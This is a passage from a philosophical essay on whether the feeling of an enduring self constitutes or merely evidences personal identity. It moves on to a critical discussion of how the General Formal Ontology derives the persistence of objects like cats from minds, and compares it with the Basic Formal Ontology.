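In *So It Goes*, Velleman (2006) also explains the belief in a lasting self as a product of the mind, and uses it to explain why time seems to pass. He remembers blowing out the candles on his birthday cake in 1957. A woman called Jane Doe could imagine the same scene through the eyes of the five-year-old. If she said "I imagined that I was the birthday boy", the second "I" would stand for the boy, and she would not think that she had ever been him. Velleman's memory has much the same form, but he can't help taking the boy to be the man who now remembers. He merges two momentary subjects, so it seems to him that a single self was wholly present both times. Looking forward to his seventy-fifth birthday has the same effect.

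Velleman connects this illusion with a puzzle about time. When we say that midnight is drawing nearer, there must be something it is drawing nearer to. That can't be nine o'clock, because nine o'clock and midnight are always three hours apart. It has to be a single thing that exists at nine and again at ten, and the enduring self seems to fit. If I am wholly present at nine and wholly present at ten, midnight has come closer to me. If I merely perdure, with a different part of me present at each time, I am like a performance of a symphony. Its last note is closer to midnight than its first, but the performance doesn't move towards midnight. In the same way, my head is closer to the ceiling than my feet are, but that doesn't mean I am moving towards the ceiling. Velleman concludes that if we really stopped thinking of ourselves as enduring, time would no longer seem to pass. He thinks that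 stopping would take long training in meditation, as Buddhists say, and that philosophical argument alone wouldn't be enough.

Velleman offers what he calls a small bit of evidence. People who lose themselves in a sport or a book also lose track of time, while boredom makes them painfully aware of themselves and of passing time. But a listener who loses herself in a melody still hears one note follow another, or she would not hear a melody. So even if Velleman is right about the passage of time, the experience of succession doesn't depend on believing in an enduring self. If a defender of the constitutive reading relied on the feeling that time passes, she would be grounding the self in something that belief in the self produces. But she needs only the experience of succession, which Velleman doesn't challenge.

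Velleman's explanation of the illusion is plausible as an account of why memory fails to prove that we endure. A memory would present the birthday party from the inside in the same way whether or not he had endured since then. It is less clear that the belief in endurance is incoherent, as he claims. He begins with subjects that exist only at one moment, which by definition can't exist at another. But someone who believes in endurance would say that a thing can be wholly present at a moment without being confined to it. (In *How to Endure*, five years later, Velleman and Hofweber proposed a sense of "endure" that they considered coherent.) Velleman also doesn't deny that we persist, since he thinks that we perdure. His memory of the cake can still be good evidence that he was once that boy, if this means only that the boy and the man are parts of one life.

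### How far the feeling reaches

Paul (2016), in *The Subjectively Enduring Self*, does not treat the feeling of endurance as a mistake. She compares two ways of thinking about ourselves at other times to two views in a computer game. The main picture shows the scene through the character's eyes, while a small map in the corner shows the character as a dot. When you imagine what you will be doing in thirty seconds, you will probably see it through your own eyes, but when you imagine the distant future, you are more likely to see yourself from outside, as you would see someone else. Paul cites experiments by Pronin and Ross (2006) in which a distance of a single day was enough to make people take the outside view more often.

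Paul calls the period for which the inside view comes naturally a window. Within it, she says, we experience ourselves as one enduring point of view, and this is a real feature of what she calls subjective reality. It is compatible with our being made of temporal parts. The window moves with us, and small changes add up until a past self no longer seems to be the same self as the present one. Being the same self in this sense is therefore not transitive, so it can't be numerical identity. It depends on how alike the points of view are, which makes it closer to qualitative identity.

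A sudden change can limit how far ahead a person can imagine their own life. Paul describes a saxophonist, blind from birth, who is about to have an operation that will let him see. He has built his life and his music around sound and touch, and he cannot imagine from the inside what his life will be like afterwards. Yet he knows that he will still be there after the operation, and he is surely right. So being unable to project oneself into a future life is no evidence that somebody else will live it. Paul's account explains why the listener seems to herself to last through the note, but it leaves open how much this impression proves.

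In *The Illusion of the Enduring Self*, Balog denies that introspection reveals a more ambitious kind of enduring self. She targets the view, defended by Martine Nida-Rümelin, that each of us is a simple, non-physical thing. Nida-Rümelin asks us to imagine that we are about to have Wholly's operation. We seem to understand clearly what it would be to wake up as Lefty and not as Righty, even though the two outcomes do not differ physically or psychologically. Nida-Rümelin concludes that the difference must lie in where a simple self goes.

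Balog answers that this apparent clarity comes from the word "I". We use it to refer to ourselves without relying on any description, so in imagination we can attach it to anything. I can imagine waking up as an elephant, a mouse or a dolphin, but this doesn't show that I could be one. According to Balog, Nida-Rümelin mistakes the simplicity of the concept for simplicity in the thing it stands for. Balog holds that I know which present experiences are mine because I am aware of them together, and that I can tell myself apart from an exact twin with complete certainty. But I have no such awareness of tomorrow's experiences, so neither of the people who wake up after the operation could know that she was the original patient.

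This contrast is convincing when applied to tomorrow, but it leaves out the next half-second. If the listener is aware of *do* and *re* together within one specious present, her awareness of what is hers already covers a short stretch of time. Duncan's thought may fit inside that stretch, but the birthday party in 1957 certainly doesn't. For longer periods, Balog thinks that memory and other psychological connections make someone the same self. If so, the listener's memory of last year's concert is good evidence that she was there, because it is part of what makes her the same self as the person who was there.

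### A minimal self

Strawson's Episodics, Velleman's birthday boy and Schroer's sailor all concern a rich sense of oneself. Zahavi (2012), in *The Time of the Self*, thinks there is also a more basic "minimal self", which none of these discussions rules out. Suppose you see a green frog, then a yellow banana, and then remember the banana. The first and last experiences differ in both object and type. Zahavi argues that they still differ less radically than your experience differs from somebody else's, because both are present to you in the first person. This "for-me-ness" is a matter of how an experience is given, whatever the experience is of, and not a further quality like scarlet or sour. The minimal self is this first-personal character, and it does not exist apart from the stream of experience.

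Georges Dreyfus, writing about Buddhist views, accepts that experience has this character at each moment but denies that any self lasts. Zahavi replies that we can't fully separate the two questions. On Husserl's analysis, even a present experience includes retention and protention, so unity at a time requires some unity over time, however short. The minimal self therefore has a little duration as part of its structure, and this duration doesn't depend on a narrative.

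Balog doubts that we are aware of our experiences in this way when we are not reflecting on them. She compares the idea to a child's belief that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he looks. Even if Zahavi is right, there could still be a relay of subjects, each lasting for one specious present and passing its contents to the next. Zahavi finds this absurd because he thinks that my relation to an earlier subject in the relay would be like my relation to another person. That doesn't seem to follow, since the earlier subject's experiences would lead directly to mine in a way that another person's do not.

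He also has a quick answer to the problem of sleep, which is that any experience I live through in the first person is mine, whenever it occurs, so I don't need an unbroken stream of experience. On his view, there are no long periods of unconsciousness from my own perspective, and I connect with an embarrassment I felt yesterday just as I connect with one I felt this morning. But my neighbour also lives through her experiences in the first person, and we still need to know what makes some first-person experiences mine and others hers. A replica with copies of my memories would also connect with yesterday's embarrassment just as easily.

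Zahavi seems prepared to concede some of this. He answers the objection that continuity is not identity by saying that the continuity of the stream is enough for the kind of identity he wants to preserve, and that anyone who finds it insufficient is looking for the wrong kind. He also grants that the minimal self may not last as long as a human life, and that it can't explain why we hold people responsible for acts they have forgotten. His account supports the evidential reading over a few seconds, since an experience that presents *do* as just past also presents it as something I heard. The listener needs other evidence of being the same self after a night or a year.

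If Stokes is right that the self we feel and the self a theory describes can be different objects, these writers may be talking about different things. Strawson can then feel like a new self this morning and still be the same human being as yesterday, without contradiction. The feeling can still support the evidential reading, because evidence does not have to be about the thing it supports, as smoke is good evidence of fire. The listener's memory presents last year's concert from the inside but doesn't show what kind of thing was sitting in her seat. It is still good evidence that this human being was in the hall, because human brains very rarely acquire such memories any other way.

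## Ordinary objects as products of experienced continuity: the General Formal Ontology, 2006 to 2025

Herre proposed that the persistence of objects such as tables depends on the persistence of selves, though people who doubt that they themselves last from one year to the next seldom doubt that their kitchen tables do. His proposal is part of the General Formal Ontology (GFO), a system for organising knowledge in computers.

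### What a top-level ontology is for

In computer science, an ontology is a formal account of the kinds of things in some field and the relations between them. A hospital's ontology might cover patients, drugs and operations. A top-level ontology covers the kinds found in almost every field, such as objects, processes, times and properties, so that people can combine data from separately built systems.

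Persistence is also a practical problem. Suppose a nurse takes a patient's temperature four times a day for a month. The hospital's database then holds about 120 readings, each describing the patient at one time, and it must record that they all belong to the same patient.

Researchers at the University of Leipzig began the project behind GFO in 1999 and released the first version in 2006. They have used it mainly in medicine and biology. In *Towards GFO 2.0* (2020), Burek, Loebe and Herre mention an ontology for cell-tracking experiments, which links observations made at separate times to cells that last, change and divide.

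### A cat crossing a street

Suppose a cat crosses a street in eight seconds. Herre distinguishes three kinds of thing in this example. The crossing is a process. It has temporal parts, such as its first four seconds, and is never wholly present at any instant. The cat as it is at each instant t, perhaps with one paw in the air, is what Herre calls a presential, C(t), an individual that is wholly present at a single instant. The cat itself, C, is a continuant. It can lose some fur on the way across and still be the same cat.

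Only the continuant can change. A presential doesn't exist for long enough, and a process contains changes but does not itself change. The cat changes by exhibiting different presentials at different times.

Processes are the most basic of the three. Restricting a process to one instant gives a presential, which Herre calls a boundary of the process. But he denies that a process is the sum of its boundaries, much as one might deny that a line is made up of points. Every presential depends on some process, and continuants are creations of the mind.

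We use ordinary names without making these distinctions. If John eats breakfast, the John who eats can't be a presential, because eating takes time. But Herre argues in *General Formal Ontology (GFO)*, an overview from 2010, that John is not just a process either. He thinks that any natural process extends further into the past and the future, so we couldn't tell from a process alone where John begins and ends. A full description of John therefore needs all three.

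Herre rejects the view that John simply endures, because he thinks being wholly present at a time is incompatible with persisting. If the newborn Caesar is wholly present at one time and the fifty-year-old Caesar at another, he says, there are two entities, and persistence would require them to be identical. He therefore divides the enduring thing into presentials, which are wholly present, and something else that persists. A believer in endurance can reply that "the newborn Caesar" just describes the one Caesar as he was at birth, so we need not posit presentials in addition to him.

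### One process for each object

An axiom connects the three kinds of thing. Herre writes MatCont(C) for "C is a material continuant", Proc(P) for "P is a process", lft(C) for the lifetime of C and tempext(P) for the stretch of time that P takes up. He also writes exhib(C, t, M) for "C exhibits the presential M at t", and procbd(P, t, M) for "M is the boundary of P at t". The axiom is then:

∀C (MatCont(C) → ∃P (Proc(P) ∧ lft(C) = tempext(P) ∧ ∀t ∀M (exhib(C, t, M) ↔ procbd(P, t, M))))

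In words, for every material continuant there is a process that lasts exactly as long, and the presentials that the continuant exhibits are exactly the boundaries of that process. If the cat lives for fourteen years, its process lasts the same fourteen years, and the crossing is an eight-second part of it. We can get one presential, the cat with its paw in the air, either by considering the cat at that instant or by cutting the process there.

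The last clause in the 2013 text reads procbd(C, t, M), with C where the formula above has P. This must be a misprint, because Herre's own definition puts a process in that position and he holds that no continuant is a process. Read literally, the clause would imply that the cat never exhibits a presential. P would also have no connection with the cat except its length, so the life of a dog that lived at the same time would also qualify as P. Burek and colleagues give a shorter form of the axiom with the process in the right place. They pair each object with a process, and require that the object exhibits a presential at an instant if and only if that presential is the boundary of the process at that instant. They leave out the clause about lifetimes, but it follows if an object exhibits a presential at every instant of its life and at no other.

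Neither version refers to a mind. Someone who thinks cats are as real as anything else can accept that every cat has a life and that the cat at an instant is a cross-section of that life. The claim that minds create continuants therefore needs a separate argument.

### Switching off a lamp

GFO's account of time comes from Brentano's later work on continuous things. Its basic items are intervals, called chronoids. Each chronoid has two outer boundaries and infinitely many inner ones. These boundaries are instants, and they cannot exist without an interval. Two distinct boundaries can coincide, meaning that there is no time between them.

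Suppose a lamp is lit from nine o'clock until ten, then goes dark instantly and stays dark until eleven. If we treat times as real numbers, we have to say what state the lamp is in at exactly ten. If it is lit, there is no first instant of darkness, because every dark instant comes after another dark instant. If it is dark, there is no last instant of light. If it is both, we contradict ourselves, and if it is neither, there is a gap. Maitzen (2017), in *Substantial Change*, quotes Robert Nozick's statement of this old problem.

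GFO's solution uses two intervals, L for the light and D for the darkness. Let r be the right-hand boundary of L and d the left-hand boundary of D. The two boundaries coincide but are distinct. The lamp is lit at r and dark at d, so the light has a last instant, the darkness has a first, and no time passes between them. The drawback is that "Was the lamp lit at ten?" has no single answer until we say which boundary we mean.

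Coinciding boundaries can also describe the hidden handover between the violinists. Russell had to suppose that the two sounds shared an instant, but in GFO the first sound can end at a boundary that coincides with the boundary where the second begins, with no gap and no shared instant.

But the absence of a gap doesn't show that one thing was there throughout. The lit lamp at r and the dark lamp at d are different presentials, and a magician might have exchanged one lamp for another at that moment. Herre therefore requires a process to be coherent. Its boundaries must have the right causal connections and what he calls an ontic connection. If a vase breaks into three pieces, each piece has this connection to the vase because its matter came from the vase. Herre does not define coherence, which he treats as a basic notion for axioms to describe.

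### From a lasting self to a lasting cat

Herre's argument for tracing the identity of objects to the mind runs roughly as follows:

1. A presential exists at only one instant, and a process is never wholly present at any instant, so neither is a thing that stays the same while it changes.
2. We nevertheless take cats and trees to be such things.
3. A person feels identical at different times, and introspection presents time to her as a continuous flow.
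4. When she perceives a series of snapshots of a cat, her mind applies this identity to them.
5. In this way her mind creates a continuant, a single cat that she perceives as the same throughout, as it creates a single figure from the frames of a film.
6. So the identity of ordinary things over time rests on personal identity and the structure of experienced time.

Herre compares this with a letter in which Leibniz describes duration as an infinity of strokes of God, each creating everything anew. The presentials correspond to the strokes, and the passage from one to the next is an illusion produced by our sense of flowing time. Unlike Leibniz, Herre adds a real process that underlies the presentials.

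Herre's order of construction is unusual because it requires a self, or at least the feeling of being one, before there can be an ordinary object such as a cat. Carnap planned to construct physical things before the self, and Hume used the same easy passage of thought to explain our belief in both.

The fourth step is the weakest. A woman who stands at the kerb for a minute feels that she is the same person throughout, whether one cat goes by or twenty cars. Since the feeling is the same either way, it can't explain why she combines some snapshots into one cat and sorts others into twenty cars. It might explain where she got the idea of a lasting thing, but she needs something else to determine when to apply it. Even the origin of the idea is open to doubt because of people like Galen Strawson, who doesn't feel that the self he now is was there ten years ago but presumably has no trouble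 believing that his desk was.

It is also doubtful that anyone perceives the snapshots. Unlike a film frame, which stays on the screen for a fraction of a second, a presential has no duration. James thought that we infer the durationless instant and never experience it. Herre himself points out that an object's velocity at an instant can't be determined without a longer interval, so nobody could tell from one presential whether the cat was running or standing still. If perception takes in short stretches of time from the start, as the extensional and retentional models imply, people see the cat moving and don't have to assemble its movement from snapshots. The mind may still have to link longer stretches, for instance when the cat disappears behind a van.

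### The mind that does the creating

A mind that makes a cat out of snapshots presumably has to last while it does so. If minds are continuants, then some mind must have created this one. It could not have created itself, because it would already have had to exist. If another mind created it, the same question arises about that mind.

The regress is hard to avoid within GFO's earlier account of persons. In 2010 Herre treated the continuant John, which he then called a perpetuant, as a cognitive construction that captures important aspects of John's personal identity. In 2013 he derived such constructions from personal identity. If John is a continuant like the cat, the explanations of continuants and of personal identity depend on each other.

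If instead a mind is not a continuant, then at least one thing is identical over time without anyone having created it, and we would need a reason why a cat could not be another. Consciousness might be the reason, since a cat's fur and bones don't feel that they have lasted. But we would still have to explain how a feeling of having lasted makes anything last. The claim that it does is the constitutive reading applied to persons, which Herre does not defend. He rejects memory-based definitions of personal identity as circular, for much the same reason as Butler, and offers no other definition.

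He suggests, explicitly as speculation, that personal identity may come from a level of the self below consciousness. He quotes Schopenhauer, who held that the subject who wills is identical to the subject who knows, and called this identity the "Weltknoten", or world-knot, and therefore inexplicable. Schopenhauer's puzzle is how the "I" that wants a drink can be the "I" that is aware of wanting it. This puzzle arises at a single moment, so even if Schopenhauer was right that nobody can explain it, that gives us no reason to think a person's identity from one day to the next is also inexplicable.

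The best way out of the circle uses GFO's own categories. Herre says that momentary states of consciousness are boundaries of a continuous stream, so he could classify the stream as a process. A process can take eight seconds to do something without being wholly present in any one of them. Its later phases might include a feeling of having been there all along, and this feeling might lead it to produce the ideas of a lasting cat and a lasting self. This account doesn't require anything to endure or to create itself.

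However, Herre's account uses only the feeling of being identical, not the fact. He alternates between the two, saying in one place that a mind is identical at different times and in another that a person feels identical. If the feeling is enough, he has explained how we come to think of cats as lasting but has not reduced their identity to personal identity. If he needs the fact, his account is circular again.

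### Before there were minds, and when minds disagree

The Moon orbited the Earth for billions of years before anything had a mind. If only a mind can create a lasting thing, it seems that no lasting Moon existed during that time.

The axiom partly answers this by giving a continuant the same lifetime as its process, rather than one that begins when somebody first thinks of it. Historians coined the name "Hundred Years War" long after the fighting, but the war they named began in the fourteenth century. Similarly, a mind that creates the Moon today could create something with a lifetime of billions of years. This explains the past of a world that eventually contains minds. A world that never contains any would have a Moon-process, but nothing that was the same Moon from one year to the next. Many people will find this hard to believe, because adding an observer to such a world shouldn't change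 how many moons it has.

Disagreement is a different problem. Suppose a cat walks behind a van and a similar cat comes out at the other side. One onlooker thinks it is the same cat, while her friend thinks there are two. If each mind creates its own continuants, there is one cat for her and two for him, and neither is mistaken. Herre's work suggests a better answer. He explains that speakers share the meaning of a word such as "ape" through an agreement that grows out of communication, and one might say that they share continuants such as cats in the same way. But agreement doesn't seem to be enough either, because the two friends could agree that there was one cat and then find a second one under the van.

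The presence of two processes presumably shows that they are wrong. Looking at the underlying processes is also the natural way to distinguish a cat from a figure in a film. Herre thinks that the mind makes continuants in the same way in both cases, and a viewer may feel just as sure that one figure has crossed the screen. But a cat's snapshots are boundaries of a single process with the right causal connections, whereas the projector shows a series of separate stills. If the mind does the same thing in both cases and only one of them contains a lasting object, the difference cannot come from the mind's activity.

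Even the snapshots may be less objective than Herre assumes when he ranks them with processes, above continuants. Galton's *The Treatment of Time in Upper Ontologies* lists frame-dependence among the issues such systems face. According to relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which events in different places are simultaneous. The cat at an instant has to include its nose and its tail at the same time, so two such observers would cut one process into slightly different presentials. The differences would be far too small to notice in a cat, but they mean that "the cat at t" is incomplete without a frame of reference.

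### What the process contributes

Herre's main defence against the charge of subjectivity is a doctrine he calls integrative realism. It holds that material things have dispositions that do not depend on any mind but need one to unfold. A tomato has an objective disposition to look red, but the red appears only when someone sees it. *The Axiomatic Foundation of Space in GFO* (Baumann and Herre, 2011) applies the idea to space. The space we see and feel our way around in depends on us, but every material object has its own disposition to produce that space.

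Herre treats time in the same way. He includes duration, order, change and persistence among the phenomena that depend on the mind, and says that material things have mind-independent dispositions to generate them. This makes the Moon easier to account for. Before there were minds, it would have appeared as one lasting thing to anyone watching, just as a tomato in a dark cupboard would look red if someone opened the door.

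But the defence makes it harder to claim that processes are more objective than continuants. A process takes up an interval of time, and intervals belong to time as it appears to us. Herre concedes in a footnote that processes are "not completely free of cognition". If a process and a cat are both ways in which something mind-independent appears, the process is a weaker basis for the cat than it first seemed.

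Suppose we set that difficulty aside. If a process disposes anyone who watches it to see one lasting cat, it presumably does so because of its coherence, meaning the causal connections between its phases and the matter that passes from one to the next. Then the process grounds the cat's identity, and our experience is only how we find out about it. The evidential reading, not the constitutive one, would be true of cats.

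Coherence cannot be the whole ground of identity, though, as Herre's example of a dividing cell shows. One cell changes shape continuously until there are two. The process is coherent throughout, and a biologist could watch all of it through a microscope without any break in her experience. The number of cells changes from one to two because a cell has to be a connected whole. That condition comes from the concept of a cell, not from the coherence of the process or the continuity of her experience. Likewise, a coherent process leads from the vase to its pieces, but the vase no longer exists because three separate pieces are not a vase.

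Minds may still contribute something to identity over time if they decide which concepts to use. Someone interested in clay can follow the same lump after a vase breaks, while someone interested in vases will stop at the break. But this contribution comes from thought and language, not from the feeling that one moment passes into the next.

Coherence and experience can conflict, as in the case of the ship whose planks are replaced one by one. Suppose workmen repair a ship for years, keep the old planks and build a second ship from them. According to Herre, only the ship made of the old planks has an ontic connection to the original. A sailor who had watched the ship every day would probably say that the repaired one is the original. He could add that it consisted of nearly the same planks on any two successive days, so a chain of close connections leads back to the original. In his remark,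 Herre addresses only one ingredient of coherence and doesn't explain why this chain should not count.

Toyoshima, in *Foundations for Ontology of Persistence*, sees two ways to interpret GFO. Taken literally, the claim that minds create continuants could mean that strictly speaking nothing persists. The cat is then like the figure in the film, and this is the constructive reading in Hume's sceptical form. On the second interpretation, GFO contains its own version of perdurance, since it explains a cat's changes by presentials and presentials by processes, which are spread out in time. In that case "This is the same cat" can be true, but experience doesn't make it true. Baumann and Herre deny that GFO is a theory of endurance or of perdurance. That is fair as a classification, because GFO has continuants as well as processes and does not treat a process as a sum of momentary stages, but it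 doesn't settle which of Toyoshima's interpretations is right about the cat.

### Starting from the cat

The Basic Formal Ontology, or BFO, reverses the order. According to Herre, it grew out of the same Leipzig project as GFO, and the two have developed separately since June 2002. *Foundational ontologies in action*, the introduction to a 2022 journal special issue, describes BFO's purpose as helping people integrate, retrieve and analyse information in every scientific field.

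In BFO, cats are basic, and a process such as a crossing depends on the thing that crosses. Toyoshima quotes BFO's definition of continuants as entities that continue to exist through time "while maintaining their identity" and have no temporal parts. BFO also follows the rule that an ontology should represent reality, whatever anyone thinks about it. It therefore has no problem with the Moon existing before there were minds, or with the friends disagreeing about the cat behind the van. It also doesn't need a persisting mind to create anything.

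BFO avoids these objections because it doesn't answer the question that led to them. It defines a continuant, such as a cat, as something that maintains its identity over time, but doesn't explain what this consists in. That will satisfy readers who think identity needs no explanation, and those who want one can add it, for instance that the cat is a single living organism. Experience can still be evidence that the cat on the far pavement is the same cat that left the near pavement.

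Burek and colleagues object that BFO has no place for concepts, which they think give a mind access to everything else. This seems a reasonable complaint about a system for organising knowledge, but it doesn't bear directly on what makes a cat the same cat over time. Even if we need the concept of a cat to recognise one, the cat's continued existence might not depend on that concept.

The later versions of GFO keep most of the earlier framework. In 2020 Burek and colleagues began to divide the system into modules that people can use separately, and called the pairing of objects with processes a principal axiom. Loebe, Burek and Herre (2022) still present the integration of objects and processes as a distinctive feature of GFO. They also apply the ontology to five test cases, including the composition of material objects and changes in their properties. The November 2024 release, documented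 online as *General Formal Ontology (GFO)*, retains presentials, processes, time intervals and coinciding boundaries.

The derivation of objects from personal identity is much less prominent. Burek and colleagues describe objects as material entities that occupy space and endure through their lifetimes, and none of their axioms about objects mentions a self. A biologist can use these axioms to record that a cell in one image is the same cell as in the next, whatever she thinks about her own identity. Her software presumably doesn't experience its own continuity, but it can still match images of the same cell by comparing shapes and positions.
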